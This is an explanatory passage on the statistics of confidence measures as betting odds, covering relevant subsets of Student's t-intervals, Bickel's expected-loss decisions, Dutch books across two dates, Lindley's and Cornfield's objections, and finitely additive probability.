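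Only some of these gains are Dutch books in the usual sense. If the observations are 3 and 5, a statistician who sells the ticket for 7/9 is certain to lose 2/9. If both observations are 3, however, no combination of bets at prices of 7/9 for the interval and 2/9 for its complement guarantees a loss, though Buehler's opponent still wins in the long run. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* adds a betting market where well-informed traders have settled on a price of 1/3. The opponent can then buy a ticket in the market for 1/3, sell one to the statistician for 7/9, and keep 4/9 without risk.

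The market makes the long-run gain certain, but only if traders agree that the conditional coverage rate is the right price. Someone who doubts that any coverage rate is the right price for a single case could also doubt this assumption. The mispricing at 3 and 5 does not depend on it.

### Student's t with two observations

Fisher used Student's t to illustrate his claim that nobody could recognise a relevant subset, that is, one with a different coverage rate. He reasoned that the sample mean and standard deviation contain all the information in a normal sample, and that nothing else is known about the parameters. In a 1955 letter to the statistician George Barnard, cited by Zabell, Fisher wrote that this "can scarcely be disputed".

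Buehler and Feddersen's counterexample of 1963 has just two observations, x₁ and x₂, from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. The 50% t-interval is then simply the interval between the two observations. Buehler and Feddersen considered only the samples with

|x₁ + x₂| / |x₁ − x₂| < 3/2.

In these samples, the midpoint of the observations is close to zero compared with the distance between them. The interval covers the true mean in at least 51.8% of them, whatever the mean and standard deviation. So an opponent who bets on the interval at even odds, and only in these samples, has an advantage for every parameter value.

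Two effects produce this. If the true mean is 0, the interval contains it exactly when the ratio is below 1, so choosing samples with a small ratio favours intervals that contain the mean. If the true mean is far from 0, the ratio is small mainly when the two observations are unusually far apart, which makes the interval unusually wide. The opponent could measure the midpoint from any number chosen in advance, not only 0.

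Brown (1967), in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test*, found a much larger gap. With a cut-off of 1 + √2 (about 2.41) instead of 3/2, the coverage rate is at least 2/3. Brown also proved that t-intervals of every level and sample size have relevant subsets of this kind. For two observations and a nominal failure rate α below 2/3, a suitable cut-off lowers the failure rate to at most α/(2 − α), which at least doubles the fair odds. For example, with a cut-off of about 25, a 95% interval has a coverage rate of at least 97.4%, so the fair odds are at least 38:1 instead of 19:1.

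The error is always in the same direction. Robinson (1976) proved that t-intervals have no relevant subsets with coverage below the stated level, so no strategy of betting against the intervals has a positive expected gain at every parameter value. This protects someone who only bets that the intervals contain the parameter, but not the statistician in Bickel's game, who must accept bets on either side. An opponent can back the interval at 19:1 when the fair odds are at least 38:1.

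But this opponent may wait a long time for a suitable sample. If the true mean is many standard deviations from 0, the ratio is almost never small enough, so the average winnings per sample are close to zero. The scheme is therefore not super-relevant and does not violate Heath and Sudderth's condition, which forbids only average winnings above a fixed positive amount.

### Bickel's defence of overall coverage

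Bickel knows of these results and accepts that a decision maker who relies on overall coverage ignores recognisable subsets, including some where coverage is slightly too low. Bickel defends this on practical grounds, arguing that coverage before seeing the data approximates the confidence that is appropriate afterwards. Bickel compares this to the common practice of using the average information a sample would provide about a parameter instead of the information in the actual sample. Bickel also argues that resources for any analysis are limited and that only some situations call for a careful conditional analysis.

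Bickel's exclusion of pathological intervals removes the worst examples. It applies to intervals outside the parameter's possible range, such as the negative upper limits in physics, and to procedures that give less than 100% confidence to an interval that must contain the true value, as happens with the observations 3 and 5.

For ordinary intervals, the defence depends on the relevant subsets making little difference. For the t-interval, whether the difference is small can depend on whether it is measured in probability or in odds. A coverage rate of 97.4% instead of 95% is a small error in probability, but it makes the odds wrong by a factor of two, which matters to someone who has to pay out on them.

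The defence also limits what the theorem can show. If 19:1 has to be approximately fair given the available information, exact overall coverage is not enough, and the user must also check for information that would change the odds.

Such checks can be difficult. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) looks for relevant subsets in a problem about combining correlated measurements. Coverage changes as the selected measurements disagree more, but the simplest choices, those with high or low disagreement, are not relevant subsets across the whole physical range. An approximate calculation points instead to sets that combine extremely small and very large disagreements, which few users would think to check.

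### When are there no relevant subsets?

*Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* aims to give general conditions under which the confidence level is a safe price for a bet on an observed interval, and calls such confidence *epistemic*. The main condition is that the confidence measure uses all the information in the data.

The construction starts with a continuous statistic T, a single number computed from the data, whose percentage points all increase with θ. The likelihood based on T is the probability density of its observed value as a function of θ. Dividing the density of T's confidence measure by this likelihood gives an *implied prior*. Multiplying the implied prior by the likelihood of the *whole* data set and rescaling gives the full confidence density.

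If T is *sufficient*, meaning the rest of the data adds no information about θ, the full confidence density equals the original one. Its levels then equal the coverage rates, and the paper concludes that no relevant subset exists. If T is not sufficient, the paper recommends conditioning on an *ancillary* statistic, a feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on θ. In the 7/9 example, the distance between the two observations is ancillary, and conditioning on it gives the correct prices of 1, 1 and 1/3.

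The theorem also requires the implied prior to be positive, have finite mass on every bounded stretch of the line, and change smoothly with the data. The interval's endpoints must stay bounded when the data do. The theorem doesn't cover the t-interval, which leaves the standard deviation unrestricted.

However, the proof has a gap. It cuts a supposed relevant subset into small pieces and concludes that at least one piece must be relevant by itself. But the piece with high coverage can vary with θ. Intervals computed from nearly identical data all miss a parameter value that is far enough away, so a small piece cannot have high coverage for every θ.

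The paper also states the theorem for any prior that meets the technical conditions, but this broader version is false. Suppose a single balance reading X of a weight θ has standard deviation 1, and the prior density of θ is e^θ. The posterior is then normal with mean X + 1 and standard deviation 1. The 95% posterior interval has a coverage rate of only 83% at every θ, so the set of all possible readings is itself a relevant subset.

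The conclusion still holds for the ordinary interval, X ± 1.96, and we can prove it directly. Suppose the coverage rate within some set of readings were at least 0.95 + ε for every θ. Average this rate over a very long stretch of θ values, weighting them equally. Because the model is symmetric in the reading and θ, 95% of the total weight attached to each reading falls on values of θ within 1.96 grams of it. The average coverage rate is therefore 95%, apart from an error due to readings near the ends of the stretch. This error becomes negligible as the stretch gets longer, so the average cannot stay at or above 0.95 + ε. The same reasoning rules out a rate of at most 0.95 − ε for every θ. An opponent betting at 19:1 therefore has no relevant subset to exploit for the balance reading.

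### Changing the price or the interval

If a relevant subset exists, one option is to keep the interval and change the betting odds on it. *Confidence as Forecast* proves that when the coverage rate given some statistic is the same for every θ, this conditional rate is the best forecast based on that statistic. This holds under any scoring rule that gives the best average score only to the true probability. In the 7/9 example, always forecasting 7/9 gives an average squared error of 0.173. Forecasting 1 when the observations differ and 1/3 when they are equal reduces this to 0.074.

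Student's t is harder because the coverage rate within Brown's subset depends on the unknown mean and standard deviation. The bound of 2/3 shows that a forecast of 1/2 is too low, but not which forecast is best. *Increasing the Confidence in Student's t Interval* (Goutis and Casella, 1992) nevertheless constructs a confidence report for the t-interval that is higher than the stated level and more accurate about whether the interval covers the mean.

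An agent can also set separate prices for buying and selling. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) reviews methods based on such pairs of prices and describes how the Dutch book theorems extend to them. In the 7/9 example, an agent who ignored the distance between the observations could pay at most 1/3 for a ticket and refuse to sell for less than 1. No opponent could then expect to profit, but almost no trades would take place.

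Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, change the intervals themselves. They call an interval procedure *bet-proof* if, roughly, no opponent who sees the data can bet against it at the stated odds and expect to win for every parameter value. They apply this test to three kinds of problem in economics:

- estimates of cause and effect that depend on *weak instruments*, outside influences that barely affect the supposed cause;
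- time series that are nearly random walks;
- models that restrict averages only to ranges.

The intervals previously suggested for these problems fail the test. Some can be empty or extremely short, even though they come from powerful statistical tests. Müller and Norets measure how badly these intervals fail and calculate bet-proof replacements numerically. Their test concerns only bets *against* an interval. Robinson's result implies that no relevant subset would make the Student's t interval fail this test, even though an opponent can profit by betting that the interval covers the parameter.

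Recent work also uses betting to construct confidence intervals, which differs from using confidence levels as odds. *STaR-Bets* (2025) does this for the mean of observations between 0 and 1. For each candidate mean, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that candidate as the observations arrive, at odds that would be fair if the candidate were the true mean. In that case, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of finishing with 20 dollars or more. The 95% interval consists of the candidates against which the gambler finishes with less than 20 dollars. These bets guarantee a coverage rate of at least 95% over repeated samples, but they do not set a price for a ticket on the finished interval.

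## Is a decision that minimises expected loss under a confidence measure coherent?

Besides pricing tickets, a confidence measure can help the laboratory with two balances choose a correction for the new one or decide whether to recalibrate it. Bickel's method averages the loss of each possible action over the confidence measure and chooses the action with the smallest average. These decisions are coherent in the static sense because the prices implied by the confidence measure cannot be combined into a Dutch book, but so are decisions based on any other probability distribution, even one that ignores the data.

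### Three decisions about a balance

The nine weight differences give a confidence measure for θ, the average amount by which the new balance reads heavier. It is the distribution of 1.2 + 0.5T, where T follows Student's t with 8 degrees of freedom. We write ϑ for a random quantity with this distribution, to distinguish it from the fixed, unknown θ.

Suppose the laboratory announces a single value *a* for θ and the loss is the squared error. The variance of T is 8/6, so the variance of ϑ is 0.25 × 8/6 = 1/3, and the expected posterior loss is

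1/3 + (*a* − 1.2)².

The best announcement is the mean of the confidence measure, 1.2 grams. This calculation requires a finite variance. Student's t has one only when it has more than 2 degrees of freedom. With three differences or fewer, every announcement has infinite expected loss, so minimising expected loss doesn't identify a best one.

Now suppose the laboratory subtracts a correction *a* from every reading. Each gram of error left in the readings costs three dollars, and each gram of overcorrection costs one. Raising *a* slightly saves three dollars per gram if ϑ is above *a* and costs one dollar per gram if ϑ is below it. It pays to keep raising *a* until

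3 × P(ϑ > *a*) = P(ϑ < *a*),

which happens when P(ϑ < *a*) = 3/4. The best correction is therefore the 75% point of the confidence measure, 1.553 grams. With equal costs, it would be the median, 1.2 grams.

The last decision is whether to act on the hypothesis that θ is above 0, for example by recalibrating the new balance. The loss from a false positive, recalibrating when θ is not above 0, is 19 times the loss from a false negative.

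| Action | Loss if θ ≤ 0 | Loss if θ > 0 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | 19 | 0 | 19 × 0.0216 = 0.41 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.9784 = 0.98 |

The laboratory should recalibrate. If p is the confidence level of θ ≤ 0, recalibrating has the lower expected loss when 19p < 1 − p, that is, when p is below 1/20. Since p is also the one-sided p-value, this rule is the one-sided t-test at level 0.05. The level here comes from the losses, whereas statisticians usually choose it by convention. If the loss from a false positive were 99 times the loss from a false negative, the level would be 0.01 and the laboratory should not recalibrate.

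The agreement with standard tests does not extend to interval hypotheses. Suppose the laboratory needs to recalibrate only if the difference is more than half a gram in either direction, and the loss from a needless recalibration is 9 times the loss from a missed one. Recalibrating then minimises expected loss if the confidence level of "between −0.5 and 0.5" is below 0.1. It is 0.095, so the laboratory recalibrates. The two-sided p-value of the same hypothesis is 0.199, so a test at level 0.1 would not reject it.

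Bickel also uses the confidence measure for prediction, by averaging the sampling model over it. The object that weighed 10 grams on a balance with a standard deviation of 1 gram has a weight with variance 1 under the confidence measure. A second reading would add an independent error with variance 1, so the predictive distribution for that reading is normal, centred on 10 with variance 2. An agent can therefore set prices for future data as well as for the parameter.

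### Two measures and the problem of indecision

No exact confidence measure is available for counts, so Bickel uses two measures, one valid and one nonconservative. For 7 successes in 10 patients, the two confidence levels for the hypothesis that the success probability θ is at most 0.5 are 0.055 and 0.172. Each action then has two expected losses, and Bickel calls the range between them an *expectation interval*.

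Suppose a hospital wants to adopt the treatment only if θ is above 0.5, and wrongly adopting it costs *k* times as much as wrongly rejecting it. The expected loss of rejecting it runs from 0.828 to 0.945. The expected loss of adopting it depends on *k*:

| *k* | Expected loss of adopting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 to 0.69 | adopt |
| 9 | 0.49 to 1.55 | undecided |
| 19 | 1.04 to 3.27 | reject |

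The results follow from Bickel's *dominance rule*. One action dominates another if no value in its expectation interval is above any value in the other's, and at least one value is lower. An agent must avoid dominated actions but is otherwise free to choose. Here the rule does not determine a choice when *k* is between about 4.8 and 17.3. Bickel considers this an honest reflection of inconclusive data and cites Henry Kyburg, who preferred to settle such cases by non-mathematical considerations rather than by an arbitrary prior.

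However, the rule can permit an action whose loss is larger than another's for every value of θ. Suppose the hospital can also adopt the treatment and pay a pointless fee of 0.01. With *k* = 9, the interval for this action is 0.50 to 1.56, which overlaps the interval for adopting without the fee, so neither action dominates the other and the rule permits paying the fee. Comparing the two actions under each measure separately would prevent this, because the fee raises the expected loss by 0.01 under both. The original choice would still be undecided, because adopting the treatment has the lower expected loss under the valid measure and rejecting it has the lower expected loss under the nonconservative one.

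If someone has to decide, Bickel suggests averaging the two measures with equal weights, which gives a confidence level of 0.113 for θ ≤ 0.5. Adopting the treatment then has an expected loss of 1.02, against 0.89 for rejecting it, so the hospital rejects it. The equal weights are a convention, and the hospital would adopt the treatment if the nonconservative measure had a weight below about 0.39. Bickel also mentions Jon Williamson's alternative, the distribution with the greatest entropy (roughly, the most spread-out one) among all the weighted averages.

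### Why there is no Dutch book

De Finetti's theorem, in the version Bickel takes from a textbook by Mark Schervish, says that an agent's prices avoid a Dutch book if and only if they all come from one probability distribution. The half that protects the confidence measure has a short proof. Suppose an agent trades one-dollar tickets on hypotheses A₁, …, Aₙ at prices equal to their confidence levels. Let sᵢ be the number of tickets on Aᵢ that the agent buys, negative if the agent sells. The agent's total gain is

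s₁(1[A₁] − P^x(A₁)) + … + sₙ(1[Aₙ] − P^x(Aₙ)),

where 1[A] is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if not. Averaged over the confidence measure, 1[Aᵢ] equals P^x(Aᵢ), so every term averages to zero and so does the total. A gain that was negative for every value of θ would have a negative average. The agent must therefore at least break even for some value of θ, and no finite set of these bets is a Dutch book.

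P-values fail this test. An agent who used two-sided p-values as prices would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if "between 0.5 and 2 grams" is true, and $0.199 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. The agent would spend $1.199 and get back $1 in either case.

Bickel adds two other arguments for coherence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, started from preferences between actions. They required that anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefer *a* to *c*. Savage also required that a preference between two actions depend only on the cases in which their consequences differ. Minimising expected loss satisfies the first condition because it ranks actions by a single number, and the second because equal losses cancel when we compare two averages.

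The other argument comes from the physicist Richard Cox, not the statistician David Cox, who proposed confidence distributions. Without using bets or preferences, Richard Cox assumed that certainty about a hypothesis determines certainty about its opposite, and that certainty about two hypotheses together depends only on certainty about one and certainty about the other given the first. From more general versions of these assumptions, and some he left unstated, he derived, up to a change of scale, the rules of probability, which confidence measures obey.

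For a pair of measures, Bickel relies on Peter Walley's theory of upper and lower probabilities. The agent's highest buying price for a ticket is the lower of its two confidence levels, a function that Walley calls the *lower envelope*. The lowest selling price is the higher of the two levels. In the treatment example, the agent pays at most 5.5 cents for a ticket on "at most 0.5" and at most 82.8 cents for one on "above 0.5". Buying both at these prices costs 88.3 cents and returns a dollar.

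The proof for a single measure carries over with one change. Under the valid measure, every ticket the agent buys costs no more than its average payoff, and every ticket the agent sells brings in at least its average payoff. The average total gain is therefore zero or more, so there is at least one value of θ at which the agent does not lose. This result applies to the agent's prices, but the dominance rule still lets the hospital pay the pointless fee.

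### Any probability distribution passes

The proof uses neither the data nor the coverage rate. Suppose that, whatever the nine differences are, an agent uses a normal distribution centred on 500 grams, with standard deviation 1, for how much heavier the new balance reads than the old one. That agent's prices and those of the Bayesian with a badly chosen prior are as coherent as the prices from the confidence measure.

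The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out an exception. An agent who gives a known truth a probability below 1 can suffer a sure loss without breaking the rules of probability. This happens when the interval is priced at 7/9 of a dollar even though the observations, 3 and 5, prove that θ is 4. Static coherence therefore requires only one thing of a distribution with respect to the data, which is that it give no probability to values the data rule out. With normal errors, the data rule out no values, so this requirement has no effect.

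Some other distributions based on the same data are also coherent. *A prior-free framework of coherent inference* (Bickel, 2012) describes a class of distributions in which the probability of a point hypothesis equals its two-sided p-value. For the nine differences, "no difference between the balances" would have probability 0.043 under such a distribution, but it has probability zero under the confidence measure. Both distributions avoid a Dutch book, but at odds of 99:1 against "no difference", an agent using the first would bet on it and an agent using the confidence measure would not.

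Some philosophers doubt that a Dutch book shows much even about the agents who are vulnerable to one, because such an agent can refuse to bet, and an opponent who reversed every bet would give the agent a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the sure loss as a symptom. An agent with incoherent prices regards each of several bets as fair when they cannot all be fair together, and this is a defect in the agent's valuations whether or not anyone exploits it. On this view, static coherence is worth having as a check for contradictions, but it gives no reason to prefer the confidence measure to the agent's 500 grams. That reason has to come from the coverage rates. Bickel agrees that the axioms constrain decisions only very weakly, and adds the requirement that probabilities match coverage rates.

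### The principle that static coherence leaves out

Bayesians also require an agent to change probabilities in a particular way when new data arrive. This requirement is separate from the rule for pricing a bet that is called off, with the stake returned, unless some condition holds. By a Dutch book argument for a single date, the fair price of a ticket on A, called off unless E is true, must be the probability of A and E together divided by the probability of E. For the nine differences, the price of a ticket on "θ is between 0.5 and 2", called off unless θ is positive, is 0.826/0.978, or about 84 cents. Bickel accepts this pricing rule.

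The agent sets the called-off price today. If the agent learns tomorrow that E is true, requiring the same price for an ordinary ticket on A takes a further assumption. Bickel calls this assumption the *Bayesian temporal principle*, a name he takes from Michael Goldstein. It requires the posterior to equal the earlier prior conditioned on the data. In Bickel's view, many statisticians adopt it without noticing, by defining the posterior as a conditional probability. He compares an agent who updates differently to someone whose beliefs are consistent with each other on any one day but sometimes change over time.

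Goldstein pointed out that Bayesians also break the principle in practice whenever they revise a prior or a sampling model because its predictions fit the data badly.

### A Dutch book across two dates

The best-known argument for the principle is a Dutch book that David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973. The opponent needs to know in advance how the agent will respond to new information.

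Let A be the hypothesis that a treatment is effective and E the event that its next trial succeeds. Today the agent gives E a probability of 0.5 and would pay 80 cents for a ticket on A that is called off unless E happens. But the agent also plans to value an ordinary ticket on A at only 60 cents if E does happen. Today the opponent sells the agent three bets, all at prices the agent considers fair:

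| Agent pays | Agent receives |
|---|---|
| 40 cents | $1 if A and E are both true |
| 40 cents | 80 cents if E is false |
| 10 cents | 20 cents if E is true |

The agent has paid 90 cents. If the trial fails, the agent receives 80 cents and loses 10. If the trial succeeds, the agent receives 20 cents from the last bet and sells the opponent a ticket on A for 60 cents. That ticket cancels the agent's first bet, because both now pay a dollar if A is true. The agent again receives 80 cents in total and loses 10. If the planned price were above 80 cents, the opponent would reverse all the bets.

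Bas van Fraassen objected that this works only against an agent who has settled on a rule for changing prices. Without a known rule, the opponent can't tell which side of today's bets to take. An agent can therefore depart from conditioning safely if the departure is unplanned.

Another objection is that the same kind of betting scheme also supports an implausible principle, van Fraassen's *Reflection*, under which people must trust their own future probabilities. In William Talbott's counterexample, a woman who ate spaghetti last night is 99% sure of it today. In a year she will have forgotten, and since she eats spaghetti about one day in ten, she will give it a probability of 10%. It would be absurd for her to adopt that 10% now. Yet if she doesn't, she violates Reflection, and an opponent could guarantee a gain by betting with her on both dates. David Christensen concluded that the inconsistency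 revealed by bets made at different times is not generally irrational.

Other philosophers have tried to keep the argument for conditioning while giving up the one for Reflection. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate good Dutch books over time from bad ones, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* argues that the test makes the standard for coherence too strict and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Maher, in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls the Dutch book for Reflection fallacious, but still holds that carrying out a change of probabilities that violates Reflection is irrational under suitable conditions, and derives conditioning from this.

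The best defence of the Lewis–Teller argument concerns planned departures from conditioning. An agent with a fixed rule for departing already has two conflicting values today for A in the event of E, the called-off price of 80 cents and the planned price of 60. Brian Skyrms proved a converse, that an agent who plans to condition is safe from such betting schemes.

Van Fraassen's defence is unavailable to an agent who uses confidence measures, because the significance function is a fixed rule that determines in advance which measure each possible data set will produce. Before any data arrive, the agent is protected because it has no prior, and so no prices for θ that an opponent could combine with later ones. After the first data set, it has prices for θ, and also for future data if it uses Bickel's predictive distribution. If the rule for two data sets then disagrees with conditioning, the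 Lewis–Teller bets become possible.

### Do the objections of Grundy, Lindley and Cornfield succeed?

Three statisticians used the difference between fiducial and Bayesian probabilities to attack Fisher's theory. Bickel accepts that their arguments also apply to confidence measures, because fiducial and confidence distributions usually coincide for one parameter and continuous data.

The earliest of the three objections is a counterexample in Grundy's *Fiducial distributions and prior distributions* (1956). For a class of one-parameter models in which the sample total is sufficient, Grundy proved that the fiducial distribution does not agree with the posterior from any prior.

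Grundy's result does not threaten static coherence. For one observed data set, we can usually divide the confidence density by the likelihood and treat the quotient as a possibly improper prior. Bayes's theorem then returns the confidence measure exactly. Grundy's result means that different data sets need different priors, and we cannot detect that with a Dutch book for a single data set.

Lindley's 1958 theorem shows that a fiducial distribution matches a posterior from some prior only in location models and their transformations. He called the fiducial argument inconsistent in other cases where one sufficient statistic exists for samples of every size. *Fiducial Inference* (Buehler, 1979) describes his test, which treats the fiducial distribution from a first observation as a prior, updates it with a second observation, and compares the result with the fiducial distribution from both observations.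 The two should agree if fiducial probabilities behave like ordinary priors.

Lindley's example was the waiting-time model for which Fraser's rule gives a prior that depends on the data. Suppose the two waiting times are 0.5 and 1.5, and the hypothesis is that θ is at most 1. Their sum, 2, is sufficient, and the confidence level based on it is the probability of a sum of 2 or less when θ = 1. Conditioning on the second time instead multiplies the confidence density from the first by the likelihood of the second. Bickel also proposes a third method for bringing in earlier information, which combines two independent significance functions with a fixed formula. The results are:

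| Method | Probability that θ ≤ 1 |
|---|---|
| Confidence measure from the sum | 0.346 |
| Confidence measure from 0.5, then conditioning on 1.5 | 0.353 |
| Confidence measure from 1.5, then conditioning on 0.5 | 0.344 |
| Separate confidence measures, combined by a double-exponential formula | 0.384 |

A Bayesian with one prior would get the same answer in either order. Here the order matters, so conditioning cannot be the right way to update this confidence measure if the answer must depend only on the sum. All four numbers come from ordinary probability distributions, and an agent who adopts any one of these distributions avoids a Dutch book for these data. Bickel is therefore right that Lindley's objection concerns updating.

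Suppose an agent has seen the time of 0.5 and plans to use the sum once a second time arrives. For a second time very close to 1.5, the agent's called-off price today is about 35.3 cents, but the planned price is about 34.6. If the agent also bets on the second waiting time, an opponent can still use the Lewis–Teller scheme to make a certain profit. Bickel can answer only by rejecting Dutch book arguments that involve bets made at different times, and the case for those arguments is strongest when the agent announces its rule, as this one does. The sums are small in this example, and Bickel reports that Efron likewise found the disagreement between confidence and Bayesian calculations small in most of the cases he studied.

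Lindley also pointed out that when conditioning fails, different pivots can lead to different fiducial distributions. The table shows such a gap, between 0.346 and 0.384, although both methods give exact coverage. Buehler mentions a simpler case. Let X be normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1. If the reading is 1, the usual confidence measure gives θ² ≤ 1 a level of 0.477. A measure based on X², which discards the sign of the reading, gives 0.523. An agent who posted both levels as prices for a $1 bet would lose 4.6 cents for certain, so coherence requires the agent to choose one construction and use it for every bet.

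Bickel replies that Bayesian posteriors are not unique either, because statisticians have never agreed on a prior that represents ignorance. In his view, choosing an interval procedure is like choosing a prior, and every inference that follows from the choice is coherent. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a single correct distribution. But Fisher claimed uniqueness for fiducial probability, and that claim doesn't hold for confidence measures. The user has to justify the choice of procedure, for instance by preferring one based on the sum of the waiting times because the sum is a sufficient statistic.

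Cornfield made the most direct objection in 1969, arguing that fiducial probabilities could not be reasonable betting odds. Lindley had shown that they are usually not Bayesian posteriors, and Cornfield held that conditional bets at any other odds lead to certain loss. Bickel answers that this second step confuses two kinds of conditional bet. The prices an agent sets today for called-off bets must agree with the agent's other prices today, and a confidence measure meets this requirement. It does not follow that the prices must also be a prior conditioned on the data. This answer works for one observed data set, but it does not settle the game of Heath and Sudderth, in which the opponent bets against the whole rule for turning data into odds.

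*Maximum entropy derived and generalized under idempotent probability to address Bayes-frequentist uncertainty* (Bickel, 2019) considers treating fiducial distributions as estimates of Bayesian posteriors. An estimate need not have every property of the thing it estimates, so the objections of Grundy and Lindley would not make fiducial distributions useless. This defence is more modest than Bickel's 2009 argument because it makes the Bayesian posterior the target, whereas the earlier argument put the confidence measure on an equal footing with the posterior.

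## What is a finitely additive probability, and where does it enter?

In the proof that a confidence measure avoids a Dutch book, the opponent has only finitely many tickets, so probabilities need to add up only over finitely many events. Some probabilities do this but fail to add up over infinitely many. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose theorem Bickel relies on, thought statisticians should allow such probabilities.

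*Finite additivity* is the rule that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true. Repeating the rule covers three events, four, or any other finite number. *Countable additivity* extends it to an endless sequence of events, no two of which can be true together:

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

Standard probability theory, which follows Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, requires countable additivity. The confidence measure for the nine weight differences has this property. It gives probability 0.328 to values of θ between 0 and 1 gram, 0.576 to values between 1 and 2, 0.071 to values between 2 and 3, and ever smaller probabilities to later intervals. These infinitely many probabilities sum to 0.978, which is the confidence level of θ > 0.

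### A uniform distribution on the whole numbers

Under countable additivity, we cannot draw a whole number from 0, 1, 2, … so that every number is equally probable. If the common probability were positive, enough numbers together would have a probability above 1. If it were zero, the probabilities would sum to 0 instead of 1. Finite additivity also rules out a positive common probability, but it allows each number to have probability zero while the whole set has probability 1.

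To build such a distribution, start with the numbers from 0 to n, all equally probable. The probability of a set is then the share of these numbers that belong to it. Now let n grow:

- A set with k members has a share of at most k/(n + 1), which shrinks to 0. Every bounded set therefore has probability zero.
- The share of even numbers approaches 1/2.
- The share of multiples of 10 approaches 1/10.

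The share of whole numbers from 0 to N that begin with the digit 1 doesn't converge as N grows. It is 111 out of 1,000 when N is 999 and 1,111 out of 2,000 when N is 1,999, and it keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2019), in *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities*, explain that a finitely additive limit still exists and must give this set a probability in that range. The existence proof uses the axiom of choice, so it doesn't specify the probability of every set, and many different limits qualify.

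The result also depends on the order in which the numbers are added. In another of their examples, stage n includes the first n² + 1 even numbers but only the first n + 1 odd ones, all equally probable. Every number is eventually included, yet the probability of an even number approaches 1. We can exclude this case by requiring that a set's probability stay the same when the set is moved one step along the line. The odd numbers are the even numbers moved by one step, so each set must then have probability 1/2.

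*Beyond finite additivity* recounts de Finetti's argument for allowing such distributions. It starts from uniform distributions on a finite set or a bounded interval, which everyone accepts. Under countable additivity, a distribution on the whole numbers cannot be uniform and must put nearly all its probability on finitely many of them. De Finetti thought a purely formal axiom should not impose such a lopsided opinion.

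### Two numbers, each almost certain to be the larger

Let M and N be independent whole numbers, both uniform in this sense. If we learn that N is one million, M exceeds it with probability 1, because the numbers up to one million together have probability zero. The same holds for every other value of N. But if we learn M instead, N exceeds M with probability 1, whatever M is.

So the probability of M > N is 1 given any value of N, and 0 given any value of M. Before we learn either number, symmetry suggests 1/2, which is also the limit as n grows when both numbers are uniform from 0 to n.

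A probability is *conglomerable* for a set of cases if the overall probability of every event lies between its lowest and highest conditional probabilities across those cases. Countably additive probabilities always have this property. Here a probability of 1/2 violates it for the values of N and for the values of M, and no other number could satisfy it for both.

This undermines reasoning by cases. Normally, if a hypothesis has the same probability whatever the data are, we can adopt that probability before seeing them. An agent whose earlier probability differs can lose money. Suppose the agent sells a one-dollar ticket on M > N for 50 cents. The opponent then reveals N, and the agent, now certain that M is larger, buys the ticket back for a dollar. The agent loses 50 cents whatever N is, even though it conditions as the Bayesian temporal principle requires. Skyrms's proof that conditioning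 protects an agent does not extend to this case.

The problem in the example might come from its conditions. "N is one million" has probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero, and we had to use independence instead. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*, point out that de Finetti's definition of coherence doesn't help here, because it allows any price for a called-off bet when the condition has probability zero.

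The same problem arises without such conditions in an example with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, a machine prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If it lands tails, the machine prints a number drawn uniformly from all positive whole numbers. Suppose it prints 3. "Heads and 3" has probability 1/16 and "tails and 3" has probability zero, so the probability of heads given a 3 is 1. The same is true for every other number, although the probability of heads was 1/2 before the toss.

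An opponent who may place infinitely many bets can exploit this without waiting for the number:

1. The agent buys a one-dollar ticket on tails for 50 cents.
2. For every k, the agent gives away a one-dollar ticket on tails that counts only if the machine prints k. The agent considers zero a fair price, since tails has probability zero given k.

If the coin lands heads, the agent loses the 50 cents. If it lands tails, the agent collects a dollar on the first ticket and pays a dollar on the ticket for the printed number, so it again loses 50 cents. With only a thousand of the free tickets, the agent would gain 50 cents whenever the coin landed tails and the number was above 1,000.

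In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) cite a theorem of Heath and Sudderth that any failure of conglomerability allows a Dutch book of this infinite kind. They apply it to conformal prediction, a method that uses ranks among past observations to build prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. Extending these ranks to probabilities for a whole sequence of future observations gives a result that is not conglomerable. A sequence of predictions can therefore have guaranteed coverage at each step and still be open to a Dutch book made of infinitely many bets.

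### The coherence axioms need only finite additivity

In comparing confidence with Richard Cox's axioms, Bickel describes the confidence measure as "a finitely additive probability distribution". This is true, but the measure is also countably additive. The axioms of de Finetti, Savage and Cox require only finite additivity, and every countably additive probability satisfies them.

The confidence measure itself is countably additive. Bickel starts with the probabilities of intervals, F_x(b) − F_x(a), and extends them with Carathéodory's theorem to a countably additive probability on all the usual sets of parameter values. The confidence measure for one observed data set is therefore conglomerable, and the paradox of M and N cannot arise within it.

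### Priors that are only finitely additive

Finite additivity matters more for priors. Suppose a Bayesian weighs an object on the balance with a standard deviation of 1 gram, starting with a uniform prior between −n and n grams. (Negative weights are impossible, but they keep the mathematics symmetric.) After a reading of 10 grams, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on 10 and cut off at −n and n. The posterior probability of the interval from 8.04 to 11.96 is 97.2% when n = 12 and 95.0% when n = 20. As n goes to infinity, the posterior converges to the confidence measure.

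The posterior's limit is an ordinary, countably additive distribution, but no ordinary distribution can be the limit of the priors. We can describe their limit in two ways:

| | Improper prior | Finitely additive prior |
|---|---|---|
| Total | infinite | 1 |
| Weight of a bounded interval | proportional to its length | 0 |
| Countably additive | yes | no |

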